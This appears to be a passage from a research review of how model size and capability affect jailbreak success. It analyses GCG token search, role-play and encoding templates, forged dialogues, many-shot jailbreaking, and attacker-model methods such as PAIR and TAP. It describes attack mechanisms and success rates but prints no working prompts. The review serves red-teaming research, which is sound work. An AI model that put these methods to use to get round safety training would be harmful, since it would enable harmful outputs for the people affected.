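They then fitted straight lines to the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the computation C:

log(p/(1−p)) = a·log C + b

The intercept b sets how vulnerable a model is at a given budget, and the slope a sets how much a larger budget helps the attacker. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. Starting from a success rate of 10 percent, a doubling gives about 18 percent if a is 1 and about 14 percent if a is 0.5. A model with a lower slope can be as vulnerable as another at a small budget but much more robust at a large one.

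With GCG against Pythia, larger models generally had lower slopes on IMDB, Spam, Helpful and Harmless. Size made almost no difference on PasswordMatch and WordLength. The other attacks gave less consistent results. Under BEAST, the larger models of both series had lower slopes on Harmless but higher ones on Spam. Under RandomToken, the slope for Pythia fell with size on PasswordMatch and rose on WordLength. The slopes come from straight-line fits, which aren't always good, and Howe and colleagues warn that the fits can mislead, specifically for Qwen2.5 on Harmless.

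A longer search raised the success rate at every model size, but against most of the larger Pythia classifiers, GCG needed more steps and gained less from each doubling of the budget. A study that attacks every model with the same small number of steps would therefore tend to find that success falls with size, even if a longer attack could break all of them.

### Three sizes from three developers

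Tan and colleagues tested GCG over a wider range of model sizes, using safety-trained chat models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. They ran it ten times per request, with 200 steps each time. The requests came from AdvBench and from a set of harmful coding requests that GPT-4o wrote.

| Target | Developer | AdvBench, phrase matching | AdvBench, GPT-4o as judge | Coding requests, GPT-4o as judge |
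| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Alibaba | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | not used | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed less often on larger models, probably because larger models have more complex loss landscapes. They rely on GPT-4o to judge whether an attack succeeded because phrase matching counted many harmless replies as successes. Phrase matching also didn't work on GPT-OSS-20B, whose written-out reasoning rarely contains the stock refusal phrases.

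The fall from 62.6 to 39.9 to 4.0 percent is large, but it is difficult to attribute to size because the three models come from three developers with different approaches to safety training. When Zou and colleagues optimized a separate string for each request, GCG succeeded on 99 percent of requests against Vicuna 7B and 56 percent against Llama 2 7B Chat. That 43-point gap between two models of equal size is wider than either drop here. On coding requests, the two smaller models differ by only 2.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either figure. If larger models simply had landscapes that are harder to search, it is unclear why this would show up on one set of requests and not the other.

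GPT-OSS-20B also differs in that it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may recognize a harmful request after the point where GCG's objective ends. Its size is ambiguous too because, like Mixtral, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 3.6 billion. If only those are counted, it is about seven times as large as Qwen2.5-0.5B, rather than forty times as large by total parameters.

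A further problem is that Tan and colleagues give a direct-request baseline for GPT-OSS-20B, where it was close to zero, but not for the two smaller models. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B refused only 55.6 percent of StrongREJECT's requests before any attack. The model may refuse more of AdvBench's requests, which are different, but it might have answered some of the 62.6 percent without an attack.

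The search budget was also small and the same for all three models. Each run evaluated about 20,000 candidates (200 steps with 100 candidate strings per step), compared with about 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. Tan and colleagues say they chose the smaller budget to keep the experiments feasible. If GPT-OSS-20B needs more steps than the small models, as the larger Pythia classifiers did, then part of the drop to 4.0 percent is due to the budget, but we can't tell how much from tests at a single budget.

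This study did not measure the loss landscape. One way to test the explanation would be to compare the final loss at each size within one model series. If the search got stuck at a higher loss on the larger models, that would support the explanation. If it reached an equally low loss and the larger models still refused, the cause would more likely be their behavior after the opening. The results of Tan and colleagues are compatible with either possibility.

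### Four sizes of Gemma 3

A more recent experiment avoids the confound of comparing models from different developers. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, attacked four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 with a faster relative of GCG. Their search makes smooth adjustments to weighted blends of tokens, then settles on actual tokens toward the end. The attack success rate was 100 percent at 270 million parameters, 57.7 percent at 1 billion, 33.6 percent at 4 billion and 0 percent at 12 billion. They skipped the 27-billion-parameter model because no attack had succeeded at 12 billion.

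This decline is steeper and more regular than in any of the Qwen2.5 classifier experiments, and it agrees in direction with the StrongREJECT result. But the numbers for the smaller models are unreliable. The 270-million-parameter model became incoherent under attack, so its 100 percent success rate probably doesn't mean that it gave harmful answers. The team judged success by phrase matching, which had performed very badly in its own tests on Llama 2 7B Chat. In those tests, phrase matching counted 39 percent of direct requests and 76 percent of GCG attacks as successful jailbreaks, while two safety classifiers found no successes in either case. If it was anywhere near as unreliable on Gemma 3, much of the 33.6 percent at 4 billion parameters could be false positives. The zero at 12 billion is more trustworthy in this respect, since phrase matching usually counts too many successes.

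The search had 500 steps on each of the four models. Gemma 3 has an unusually large vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which makes this kind of search harder because it has to keep a weight for every token at every position. The vocabulary is the same across the series, so it can't explain the decline by itself, though a hard search may be more likely to run out of steps on a larger model. Cakar and colleagues could not separate the effect of safety training from that of vocabulary or size.

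They propose that larger models may store refusal in a more distributed form, which would be harder to suppress. Like the rugged landscape explanation, this is untested. Their experiments on internal representations of refusal all used Llama 2 7B Chat, so they don't show how those representations change with model size.

The team attributed the larger models' resistance partly to the limited computation it used. It noted that other attackers could train longer strings for much longer, which it had chosen not to do for safety reasons. An earlier result from Zou and colleagues illustrates how much a failed search can understate a model's weakness. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, searching for a separate string for each request succeeded on 56 percent of requests, but a single string optimized on 25 requests together worked on 84 percent of 100 other requests. The two sets of requests were not identical,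 but many of the individual failures were probably failures of the search, since a string that would have worked seems to have existed. Search algorithms have also improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones with the same amount of computation.

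## Human-written templates against larger models

When a larger target resists GCG, the attacker can run more search steps. A template attack uses the same text however the target responds, so its success depends on how well the target understands the template and how often it refuses when it does understand.

### Understanding a template and refusing it

Suppose a target understands a template well enough to carry it out for a share u of the requests, and refuses a share r of those. The attack success rate is then

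ASR = u(1 − r)

Both u and r may rise with size, since a larger model should be better at following complicated instructions and at noticing the harmful request inside the disguise. Developers can also raise r by patching a template, that is, training the model to refuse it. Here is how the two effects might combine in three invented models:

| Model | Understands a simple template | Understands a complex template | Refuses once it understands | Success, simple | Success, complex |
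| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 95% | 20% | 20% | 76% | 16% |
| Medium | 100% | 70% | 40% | 60% | 42% |
| Large | 100% | 95% | 70% | 30% | 29% |

The simple template works less well on each larger model, because even the small model understands it and only the refusals change with size. The complex template works best on the medium model. Comparing only the small and medium models would therefore suggest that size makes a model easier to break with the complex template, while comparing only the medium and large ones would suggest the opposite. If safety training didn't keep up with size, r would stay flat and the complex template would work better on each larger model.

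### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 help explain which templates should work better on larger models. One is competing objectives, the conflict between safety training and a model's other training aims. To exploit it, one of their templates told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful opening. Training penalizes a model for ignoring a harmless instruction like that, and a refusal would be very unusual after such an opening. In a set of only 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4 complied with seven (22 percent) under this template, two (6 percent) when the opening was a neutral greeting, and one (3 percent) when the prompts were unmodified.

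Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. The objective used for OpenAI's early instruction-following models rewarded good answers but also penalized the model for drifting from the original model and for getting worse at predicting pretraining text. Every increase in safety therefore had to be traded off against those other terms, whatever the model's size.

Their main example of mismatched generalization, in which a model has abilities that its safety training never covered, was Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model learns the encoding from its pretraining text and can follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained no refusals of encoded requests.

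The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the larger GPT-4 fit the invented table fairly well. The role-play templates came from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo complied | GPT-4 complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play template "AIM" | 97% | 75% |
| Role-play template "developer mode" | 78% | 53% |
| Same, with a rant added | 97% | 50% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% |
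| Direct request | 3% | 3% |

The popular role-play templates succeeded less often against GPT-4 than against the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, while encoded requests succeeded more often. Wei and colleagues read every reply and labeled it as compliance, refusal or unclear, using the last label for replies that misunderstood the prompt or missed its subject, so u and r can be estimated separately. For Base64, 91 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear and none of GPT-4's were, so u rose from about 9 percent to 100 percent. GPT-4 refused two thirds of the encoded requests but still complied with far more of them than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could hardly decode them.

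When prompts were encoded in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, 62 percent of GPT-4's replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to read the cipher, in which case a prompt ineffective against GPT-4 could become a jailbreak.

Size may not be the only cause of these differences, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 probably had different safety training. Claude v1.3 refused every request in the role-play templates, which Wei and colleagues took as a sign of training against harmful role-play. Size and training changed which templates worked, but each of the three models complied with all 32 prompts under at least one of 28 attacks.

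Researchers still use this framework, but according to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they don't yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests combinations of attacks that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that safety training didn't cover the combinations. Larger models may be more vulnerable to such combinations because they can follow more instructions at once. Wei and colleagues' combined templates had a 94 percent success rate on GPT-4 but did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

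### Attacks that work better on larger models

Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, tested an attack that asks a harmless question and then asks for a contrasting answer, which is the harmful one. The template is only partly fixed, because one language model writes the harmless question for each request and another fills in the contrasting instruction. If the target refuses, the attack is retried once with softer wording. It does not search further, so every target is attacked in nearly the same way.

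The comparison covers five pairs of a smaller and a larger model, one pair each from Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. On average, the templates succeeded more often on the larger models, by about 12 percentage points on AdvBench, 8 on XSTest and 10 on MaliciousInstructions. Each set contributed 50 requests, so each average rests on 250 replies per size. If the replies are independent, chance could produce a gap of about 9 points on any one set but only about 5 on all three together, so the overall rise is probably real. The GPT pair is a weak test of size because the models come from different generations.

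Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to better instruction-following. A model has to work out the opposite of a harmless procedure before it can describe that opposite, and larger models do this more reliably. The larger models may also have been able to recognize the attack without doing so by default. When the researchers added instructions to identify the user's intent first, success against GPT-4o fell from 74, 58 and 86 percent to zero on all three sets. Against Phi-3 mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, between 8 and 16 percent of the attacks still worked. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless questions the models would refuse with the added instructions.

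Size had a less consistent effect in a study of forged conversations. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the input look as if the target model had already exchanged messages with the attacker. In one version (DIA-I), the target appears to have started complying and only has to continue. In the other (DIA-II), it does a word-substitution task before it reaches the harmful request. The conversation's structure is fixed, but a language model writes parts of it for each request.

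The study also included DeepInception, a story-within-a-story template that is much closer to a fixed text, and DRA, which hides the request in pieces for the target to reassemble. The success rates below are for one attempt on each of AdvBench's 520 requests, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Each cell lists the smaller model first.

| Models | DIA-I | DIA-II | DeepInception | DRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
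| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 57.1% → 1.0% | 60.2% → 22.5% | 5.0% → 12.3% | 30.0% → 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.0% → 21.7% | 65.4% → 73.5% | 7.1% → 9.0% | 0.2% → 19.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 90.6% → 87.7% | 28.7% → 39.4% | 11.2% → 25.4% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 4.4% → 13.3% | 27.9% → 52.8% | 23.5% → 7.2% | 15.8% → 0.0% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to jailbreak, with Llama 3 as the exception. The DIA-II results fit this conclusion well, but DIA-I also worked slightly less often on the larger Gemma 2 model.

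They reason that larger models are more useful and that black-box attacks exploit usefulness. This assumes that a developer gives every size in a series the same safety training. For Llama 3, they drop the assumption and suggest that the 70B model had newer safety data, since its pretraining text runs to December 2023 and the 8B model's only to March 2023. But safety training could then also differ between sizes in the series where attack success rose. The date of the pretraining text is also weak evidence about the safety data, and the larger Llama 3 model was more vulnerable to DeepInception, which dates from 2023.

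DeepInception, the attack in the table closest to a fixed text, succeeded more often on the larger model in all three open-weight series. HarmBench's templates also did better against Qwen 72B than Qwen 7B. But DeepInception's increases were modest, and on a second set of 330 requests they shrank to between 1.5 and 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. Meng and colleagues note that targets rarely refuse this template but often answer with impractical science fiction. Larger models may just write more specific stories, which the judge is more likely to flag.

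An older attack gives a clearer reason to expect larger models to be weaker. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The target continues the pattern. The same examples can serve for any request, so the attack resembles a very long template. It exploits in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which appears only in sufficiently large models. Anil and colleagues found that the loss on the harmful answer falls as a power law in the number of examples n:

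−log p ≈ C·n^(−α)

If the power law's exponent α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the loss. In the original tests, larger models often needed fewer examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the power law held again, but a single model can't confirm the effect of size.

### Encoded prompts and the right level of difficulty

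Encodings show the trade-off between understanding and refusing most directly, because an attacker can adjust a code's difficulty. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2025), Huang, Li and Tang taught models invented codes within the prompt, then sent requests in those codes. More capable models were more vulnerable overall, and the codes that worked best on them were more complex. A code must be hard enough to disguise the request but easy enough for the model to answer, so a capable model can resist a code that works on a weaker one and still be vulnerable to a harder code.

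Dong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested a related idea on the Qwen2.5 series, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The target has to solve a decoding puzzle before it gets to the harmful request, and the attacker can adjust the amount of decoding. A light decoding load achieved a 100 percent success rate against the 3-billion-parameter model, but the attack needed twice the load to reach its best rate against the 32-billion-parameter model.

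The larger model would have looked more robust if the puzzle had been tested only at the lighter setting, and much weaker if only at the heavier one. A template of fixed difficulty works better against some model sizes than others, so a trend measured with a single template could partly reflect how hard its author happened to make it.

Dong and colleagues attribute the effect to overload, in which the puzzle uses up computational resources that the model needs for its safety behavior. That can't be literally true, since a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token whatever the task. Mismatched generalization would explain the results just as well, because safety training is unlikely to include requests attached to decoding puzzles. Their most useful evidence is that Llama 3 8B still answered harmless requests accurately under loads that weakened its refusals,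 so the load seems to lower r without lowering u, at least in that model.

### Patching known templates

Patching can affect a template's success far more than model size does. HarmBench includes two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June 2023 (0613) and November 2023 (1106). HarmBench's template attack uses a fixed set of texts that users had shared online.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 |
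| --- | --- | --- |
| Templates | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| Direct request | 21.3% | 33.0% |
| Transferred GCG strings | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| PAIR | 46.8% | 35.0% |

The November version complied with a third of direct requests, but with under 3 percent of the same requests when they were placed inside a known jailbreak template. If it had simply become more cautious, it would have refused more direct requests as well. It seems to have learned to refuse the templates without getting better at detecting harmful requests.

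Claude v1.3 behaved in a similar way in the tests by Wei and colleagues, refusing even a harmless control question inside the role-play templates.

OpenAI has not said what it changed between the versions or whether they are the same size. As far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, the interface applied no filters, so a separate program blocking familiar prompts is an unlikely cause. Their judge counts only successes, so some failures could be confusion instead of refusal. But PAIR, which also depends on the target following elaborate instructions, still worked on 35 percent of the requests.

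The two GPT-4 versions in HarmBench, from June and November 2023, are less informative. Template success fell from 11.3 to 2.6 percent, but direct compliance also fell, from 52 to 20 percent, on requests with a passage of context. The drop in template success could come from patching or from a general improvement in refusals.

DRA's results in the study by Meng and colleagues suggest that patching could distort comparisons between model sizes. The attack's success rate fell from 30.0 percent on Llama 3 8B to 0.2 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 11.2 to 19.0 percent on the 70B models. The larger model was therefore more robust in Llama 3 and less robust in Llama 3.1. The 8B model clearly didn't lose the ability to understand the prompt between releases, so a change in training is the most likely cause. However, nobody outside Meta can confirm that its safety data included this attack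 or explain why the 70B model didn't benefit.

Release dates alone don't predict which models resist old templates. Dong and colleagues tried a well-known public template on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their phrase-matching judge counted it as successful on 96 to 98 percent of requests to Mistral 7B and on none to Llama 3 8B. They suspected that developers had trained newer models against known attacks. But the template also failed on every request to Llama 2 7B, which is older than Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B's developers had taken no specific safety measures with it.

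### Public templates in 2026

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of public templates, covering 70 jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. It used 1,239 harmful requests, about half of them in technical language that hides the intent. Direct requests succeeded 44 percent of the time on average, and a leading public template raised this to about 73 percent. Much of the 73 percent therefore reflects requests that the models would have answered without the template.

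On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, leading public templates had a success rate of only about 6 percent. Shukla and colleagues then used a bandit algorithm, which tried the 70 jailbreaks on a separate set of practice requests and shifted toward the ones that worked. This raised the success rate to 49 percent. The templates that were most successful on other models no longer worked on this one, but less obvious ones from the same public collection still did. Testing only a few famous templates would therefore have made gpt-oss-20b look almost immune.

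The mixes of templates that the algorithm learned on small models also worked on larger ones. A mix learned on Gemma 3 12B succeeded on 87 percent of requests to Gemma 3 27B, only 2 points below a mix learned on the 27B model, and the mix from the 4B model reached 82 percent. Models in a series evidently share many weak points, probably because they share much of their training. The method did worse against a commercial model. A mix learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 21 percent of requests to xAI's Grok, though commercial services also screen inputs, and the rate varied with the settings and the time of day.

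One of these transfer tests doubles as a comparison of sizes. The team applied a mix learned on Llama 3.3 70B to four sizes of Gemma 3, none of which had influenced the mix:

| Gemma 3 target | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1B | 83% |
| 4B | 91% |
| 12B | 85% |
| 27B | 88% |

There is no trend with size. The 12B model, which had withstood Cakar and colleagues' token search, was about as vulnerable to public templates as the smaller models. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Shukla and colleagues' judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the targets. Their rates also include requests each model would have answered without a template, and they are high enough that a ceiling effect could hide a modest effect of size.

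## Attacker models such as PAIR and tree-of-attacks against larger models

Unlike a fixed template, an LLM-driven attack uses an attacker model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal. The result therefore depends on both the attacker and the target, and a study that uses only one attacker doesn't show whether its result would hold for others.

### How PAIR and TAP search for a prompt

In PAIR, the attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and the judge's score, and tries again. Chao and colleagues also have it assess how to improve the prompt before each new attempt, and give it the full history of its attempts. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so earlier failures can't make it more likely to refuse.

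With Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna 13B as the target, PAIR was most likely to produce a jailbreak at the first or second prompt of a conversation. In very long conversations, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself and the success rate dropped. Chao and colleagues therefore ran many short conversations in parallel.

PAIR's success rate also depends on the attacker's instructions. With complete instructions, PAIR succeeded on 93 percent of requests. Removing the examples lowered this to 76 percent, and removing the self-assessment lowered it to 87 percent. The smaller drop may be chance, because the same two models scored 88 percent in another of the team's experiments.

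TAP keeps the loop but searches more widely. Mehrotra and colleagues add an evaluator, a model that both filters prompts and scores answers, and repeat four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of each prompt it is working on (branching).
2. The evaluator discards variations that no longer ask for what the original request asked for (first pruning).
3. The target answers the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores the answers. The search ends if one of them is a jailbreak.
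4. Otherwise, only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round (second pruning).

PAIR is the special case of tree-of-attacks with one variation per round and no pruning. The first pruning step, which removes off-topic prompts, is useful because the easiest way to make a request acceptable is to make it harmless, so an attacker model that keeps softening its prompt may end up asking for something else.

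Mehrotra and colleagues removed TAP's additions one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo with 50 requests. The full method succeeded on 84 percent. Without branching it succeeded on 48 percent, even though the team repeated the search until it had used more queries than the full method. Without the first pruning step it succeeded on 72 percent and needed more than twice as many queries, probably because TAP keeps a limited number of prompts per round and off-topic ones displaced useful ones. That 12-point drop is only six requests, so the effect of pruning on success is uncertain, but the effect of branching is much too large to be luck.

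TAP's branching made the most difference on strong targets. With Vicuna 13B as the attacker in both methods, TAP's success rate was 30 points higher than PAIR's against GPT-4 and 40 points higher against GPT-4 Turbo. Against Vicuna 13B itself, the gain was 4 points, though PAIR had already reached 94 percent there. A wider search seems able to make up for some of an attacker model's weakness.

In Mehrotra and colleagues' experiments, attackers also did much better when they could query GPT-4 directly. TAP succeeded on 90 percent of requests when it ran against GPT-4, but only 7 of the 49 prompts that had worked on Vicuna 13B succeeded when sent unchanged to GPT-4. Prompts transferred far more easily from the stronger model to the weaker one, with 29 of the 45 that had worked on GPT-4 also working on Vicuna. PAIR's prompts showed the same asymmetry.

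These designs date from 2023, but their loop is still the usual one. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes an attacker, a target and an evaluator as the familiar pattern of the past two years, and notes that attacker models that invent their own strategies tend to find only a narrow range of them. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), TAP still succeeded on 96 percent of goals against Meta's Llama Scout, and a variant that searches a graph instead of a tree succeeded on all of them. Because the experiment had only one target, it doesn't show how model size affects robustness.

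### What makes a good attacker model

A larger attacker model should be better at reframing a request without changing its meaning, and at working out from a refusal what went wrong. Chao and colleagues compared three attacker models with Vicuna 13B as the target. As expected, Mixtral succeeded on more requests than the smaller Vicuna 13B, 88 percent against 78 percent. But GPT-3.5, which they list at 175 billion parameters, did worst, at 69 percent.

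They offer two explanations. GPT-3.5 had more safety training than the other two models, which may have had none, so it was probably less willing to write jailbreaks. It was also harder to get GPT-3.5 to answer in the fixed format that PAIR needs. An attacker model therefore has to be willing to write jailbreaks as well as able to, and its parameter count is a poor predictor of whether it is willing.

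More recent attackers seem to benefit more from feedback than PAIR did. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to take over its behavior. Before training the attacker, they had a model without safety training use the same number of queries either for independent attempts or for successive attempts, learning from each. The successive attempts succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of queries.

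This is roughly the opposite of PAIR's results with long conversations. One explanation is that a more capable attacker learns more from a refusal. But unlike PAIR's, Wallace and colleagues' attacker could also write and run code, and it received more information about each failure, including token probabilities.

### The capability gap

To see how the abilities of attacker and target combine, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets, using four LLM-driven attacks on the first 50 requests in HarmBench. Each attack had up to 25 attempts per request, and a request counted as broken if any attempt worked. For each pair, they used the highest success rate among the four attacks.

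The first version of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The February 2026 revision added more pairs and changed "laws" in the title to "trends", which seems more accurate given the exceptions described below.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two patterns stood out:

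- An attacker's success rate, averaged over targets, rises almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The correlation is above 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.
- A target's vulnerability falls sharply once its score passes that of the strongest attacker. A curve based only on the targets' scores accounts for 83 percent of the variation between them (R² = 0.83).

They combined these into one formula. The capability gap is the difference between the two scores on the log-odds scale:

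gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)). It is positive when the attacker is more capable. The success rate then follows

logit(success) = k × gap + b

The slope k determines how much a given capability advantage raises the attacker's success rate, and the intercept b determines the success rate against a target of equal capability. Panfilov and colleagues fitted both separately for each target and found median values of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

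The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds. A model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly has odds of 4 to 1. The odds that an attack succeeds are about 0.45 times the ratio of the attacker's odds to the target's, with the ratio raised to the power 1.73. Doubling the target's odds therefore cuts the odds of a successful attack by about 70 percent.

### A worked example

An attacker that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.49, and a target that scores 0.40 has a logit of −0.41, so the gap is about 0.90. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives 0.76, which corresponds to a success rate of about 68 percent. If the same attacker faces a target that scores 0.80, with a logit of 1.39, the gap is −0.90. The formula then gives −2.34, which corresponds to a success rate of about 9 percent. Whenever attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the success rate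 is about 31 percent.

So a fixed attacker would succeed less often as its targets became more capable. The middle column below shows this for the attacker that scores 0.62. The last column shows how capable an attacker would need to be to keep succeeding 68 percent of the time.

| Target's score | Success with the attacker fixed at 0.62 | Attacker's score needed for 68% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
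| 0.40 | 68% | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 51% | 0.71 |
| 0.62 | 31% | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 2% | 0.96 |

The success rate stays level if the log-odds of a correct answer rise by the same amount for the attacker and the target. If the odds triple for both models in the first row, the attacker rises from 0.62 to 0.83, the target rises from 0.40 to 0.67, and the success rate is still 68 percent. If both gain 20 percentage points instead, the attacker reaches 0.82, the target reaches 0.60, and the success rate rises to 76 percent.

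The formula also implies that a model already in use could lose most of its robustness to this kind of attack without itself changing, because attackers can switch to better models as they come out. Against a target that scores 0.62, the predicted success rate is 9 percent for an attacker model that scores 0.40, 31 percent for one at 0.62 and 68 percent for one at 0.80.

Among models that differ only in size, larger targets should be harder to break with any fixed attacker, because larger models usually score higher on capability benchmarks. A researcher who upgraded the attacker along with the target might find no effect of size, and both results could hold for the same models.

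The percentages in these examples are less certain than they look, because the median intercept of −0.79 seems inconsistent with the paper's list of fits for individual targets, where most values of b are positive. The list is unchanged from the first version, so it may be out of date. If b were 0.5, the success rate between equal models would be 62 percent instead of 31, and the attacker at 0.62 would succeed 26 percent of the time against the target at 0.80, instead of 9. The direction of the effect would stay the same.

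The formula may not predict what happens as targets grow, because each target's score is constant in its own fit. The fit shows how success changes as the attacker improves, but it can't separate the effect of the target's score from b. The gap therefore predicts success across targets only if b is about the same for all of them. The evidence for the effect of target capability is instead the separate finding that more capable targets are less vulnerable, which comes from 29 models rather than 600 pairs.

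### Does MMLU-Pro measure skill at attacking?

MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in subjects such as law and physics, and it's not obvious why answering physics questions should help a model persuade another to break its rules. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlates particularly with high scores on the test's social science sections. This makes some sense if the useful skill is something like persuasion, and it suggests that the overall score is only a rough measure of a model's ability to attack.

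The score works as a summary across many general-purpose models because they tend to get better at everything at once, so almost any broad test would rank them in about the same order. It works less well for a model trained specifically to attack. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, DialTree, against only Llama 3.2 1B. DialTree succeeded on an average of 81.5 percent of requests across 12 targets, including much larger models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4. The best earlier method it was compared with averaged about 37 percent.

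The reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate on all 12 targets compared with ordinary fine-tuning alone. Practicing jailbreaks on a 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have taught the attacker much law or physics, so the capability gap probably barely changed even though the success rate rose. The general method of attack learned on a small model also carried over to large ones, unlike the individual prompts in the TAP transfer experiments, which worked on Vicuna but mostly failed on GPT-4.

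*SIRAJ* (2025) provides similar evidence for attacks on AI agents. Its attacker model was trained partly by distillation (training on another model's output) and with only three rounds of attack per case. When given more rounds against GPT-5, it kept improving, and it gained more from them than DeepSeek-R1, a strong general-purpose reasoning model without this training.

The TAP result on GPT-4o is an even larger exception. Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna 13B, a weak model, and jailbroke GPT-4o on 94 percent of requests. If Vicuna scores 0.30 on MMLU-Pro and GPT-4o scores 0.70, which is probably generous to Vicuna, the formula with median values predicts a success rate of about 2 percent. Under the same formula, a 94 percent success rate would require an attacker that scores about 0.95.

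Some of this discrepancy comes from comparing different protocols. Mehrotra and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4o in May 2024 may have been unusually vulnerable for its capability, which would show up as a high b. The attacker's score also leaves out GPT-4's role in filtering Vicuna's prompts and scoring the replies, which made the whole system more capable than Vicuna alone. Any single score for an LLM-driven attack probably has this weakness, since the search method and the evaluator contribute too.

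### The early Llama models

The formula also assumes that a target's MMLU-Pro score is a good predictor of how well it resists attack, but four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their modest scores.

Mehrotra and colleagues' TAP succeeded on 4 percent of requests against Llama 2 7B Chat and 90 percent against GPT-4, a far more capable model. In Chao and colleagues' main experiment, PAIR succeeded on 4 percent of requests against the same Llama model and 48 percent against GPT-4. If greater capability protected a target, GPT-4 should have been harder to jailbreak than Llama.

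The most likely reason is safety training. Chao and colleagues attribute their attack's failure on Llama 2 and the early Claude models to extensive safety fine-tuning. A model with little general ability can apparently learn to refuse so readily that disguising a harmful request makes no difference. It may also refuse many harmless requests, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

The general pattern holds despite four exceptions among the 29 targets, but the exceptions change how to interpret it. Panfilov and colleagues' targets came from several developers over several years, during which models became more capable and developers became better at safety training. If both improved together, MMLU-Pro scores could correlate with robustness even if capability doesn't cause it. The early Llama models received heavy safety training but were not yet highly capable, and their robustness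 matched their training rather than their capability.

This doesn't make capability irrelevant, since a more capable model may gain more from the same safety training.

### Four attacks, 50 requests and the judge's part

Using the best of four attacks for each pair is reasonable for security, because a real attacker would also use whatever worked best. But it also affects the numbers.

The maximum of several noisy measurements is too high on average. With 50 requests and a true success rate of 31 percent, a measured rate has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If four attacks were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured rate would be about 7 points too high on average. All four attacks faced the same requests, so their errors probably overlap and the bias is smaller. The bias should also be similar for most pairs, so it would raise the curve more than it would change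 the slope.

Another is that the maximum hides differences between the attacks. Some may need a capable attacker model, for instance to keep a long conversation consistent, while others may work nearly as well with a weak one. The slope k then describes a mixture of the two kinds, and adding a fifth attack that depends less on the attacker's ability could change it.

The sample of requests is fairly small, and it may not represent all 510 in HarmBench because it is the first 50 on the list rather than a random selection. Each request accounts for 2 percentage points of success rate. This matters most for the highly capable targets, where the formula predicts only one or two successes in 50, so one success more or less can double or halve the result.

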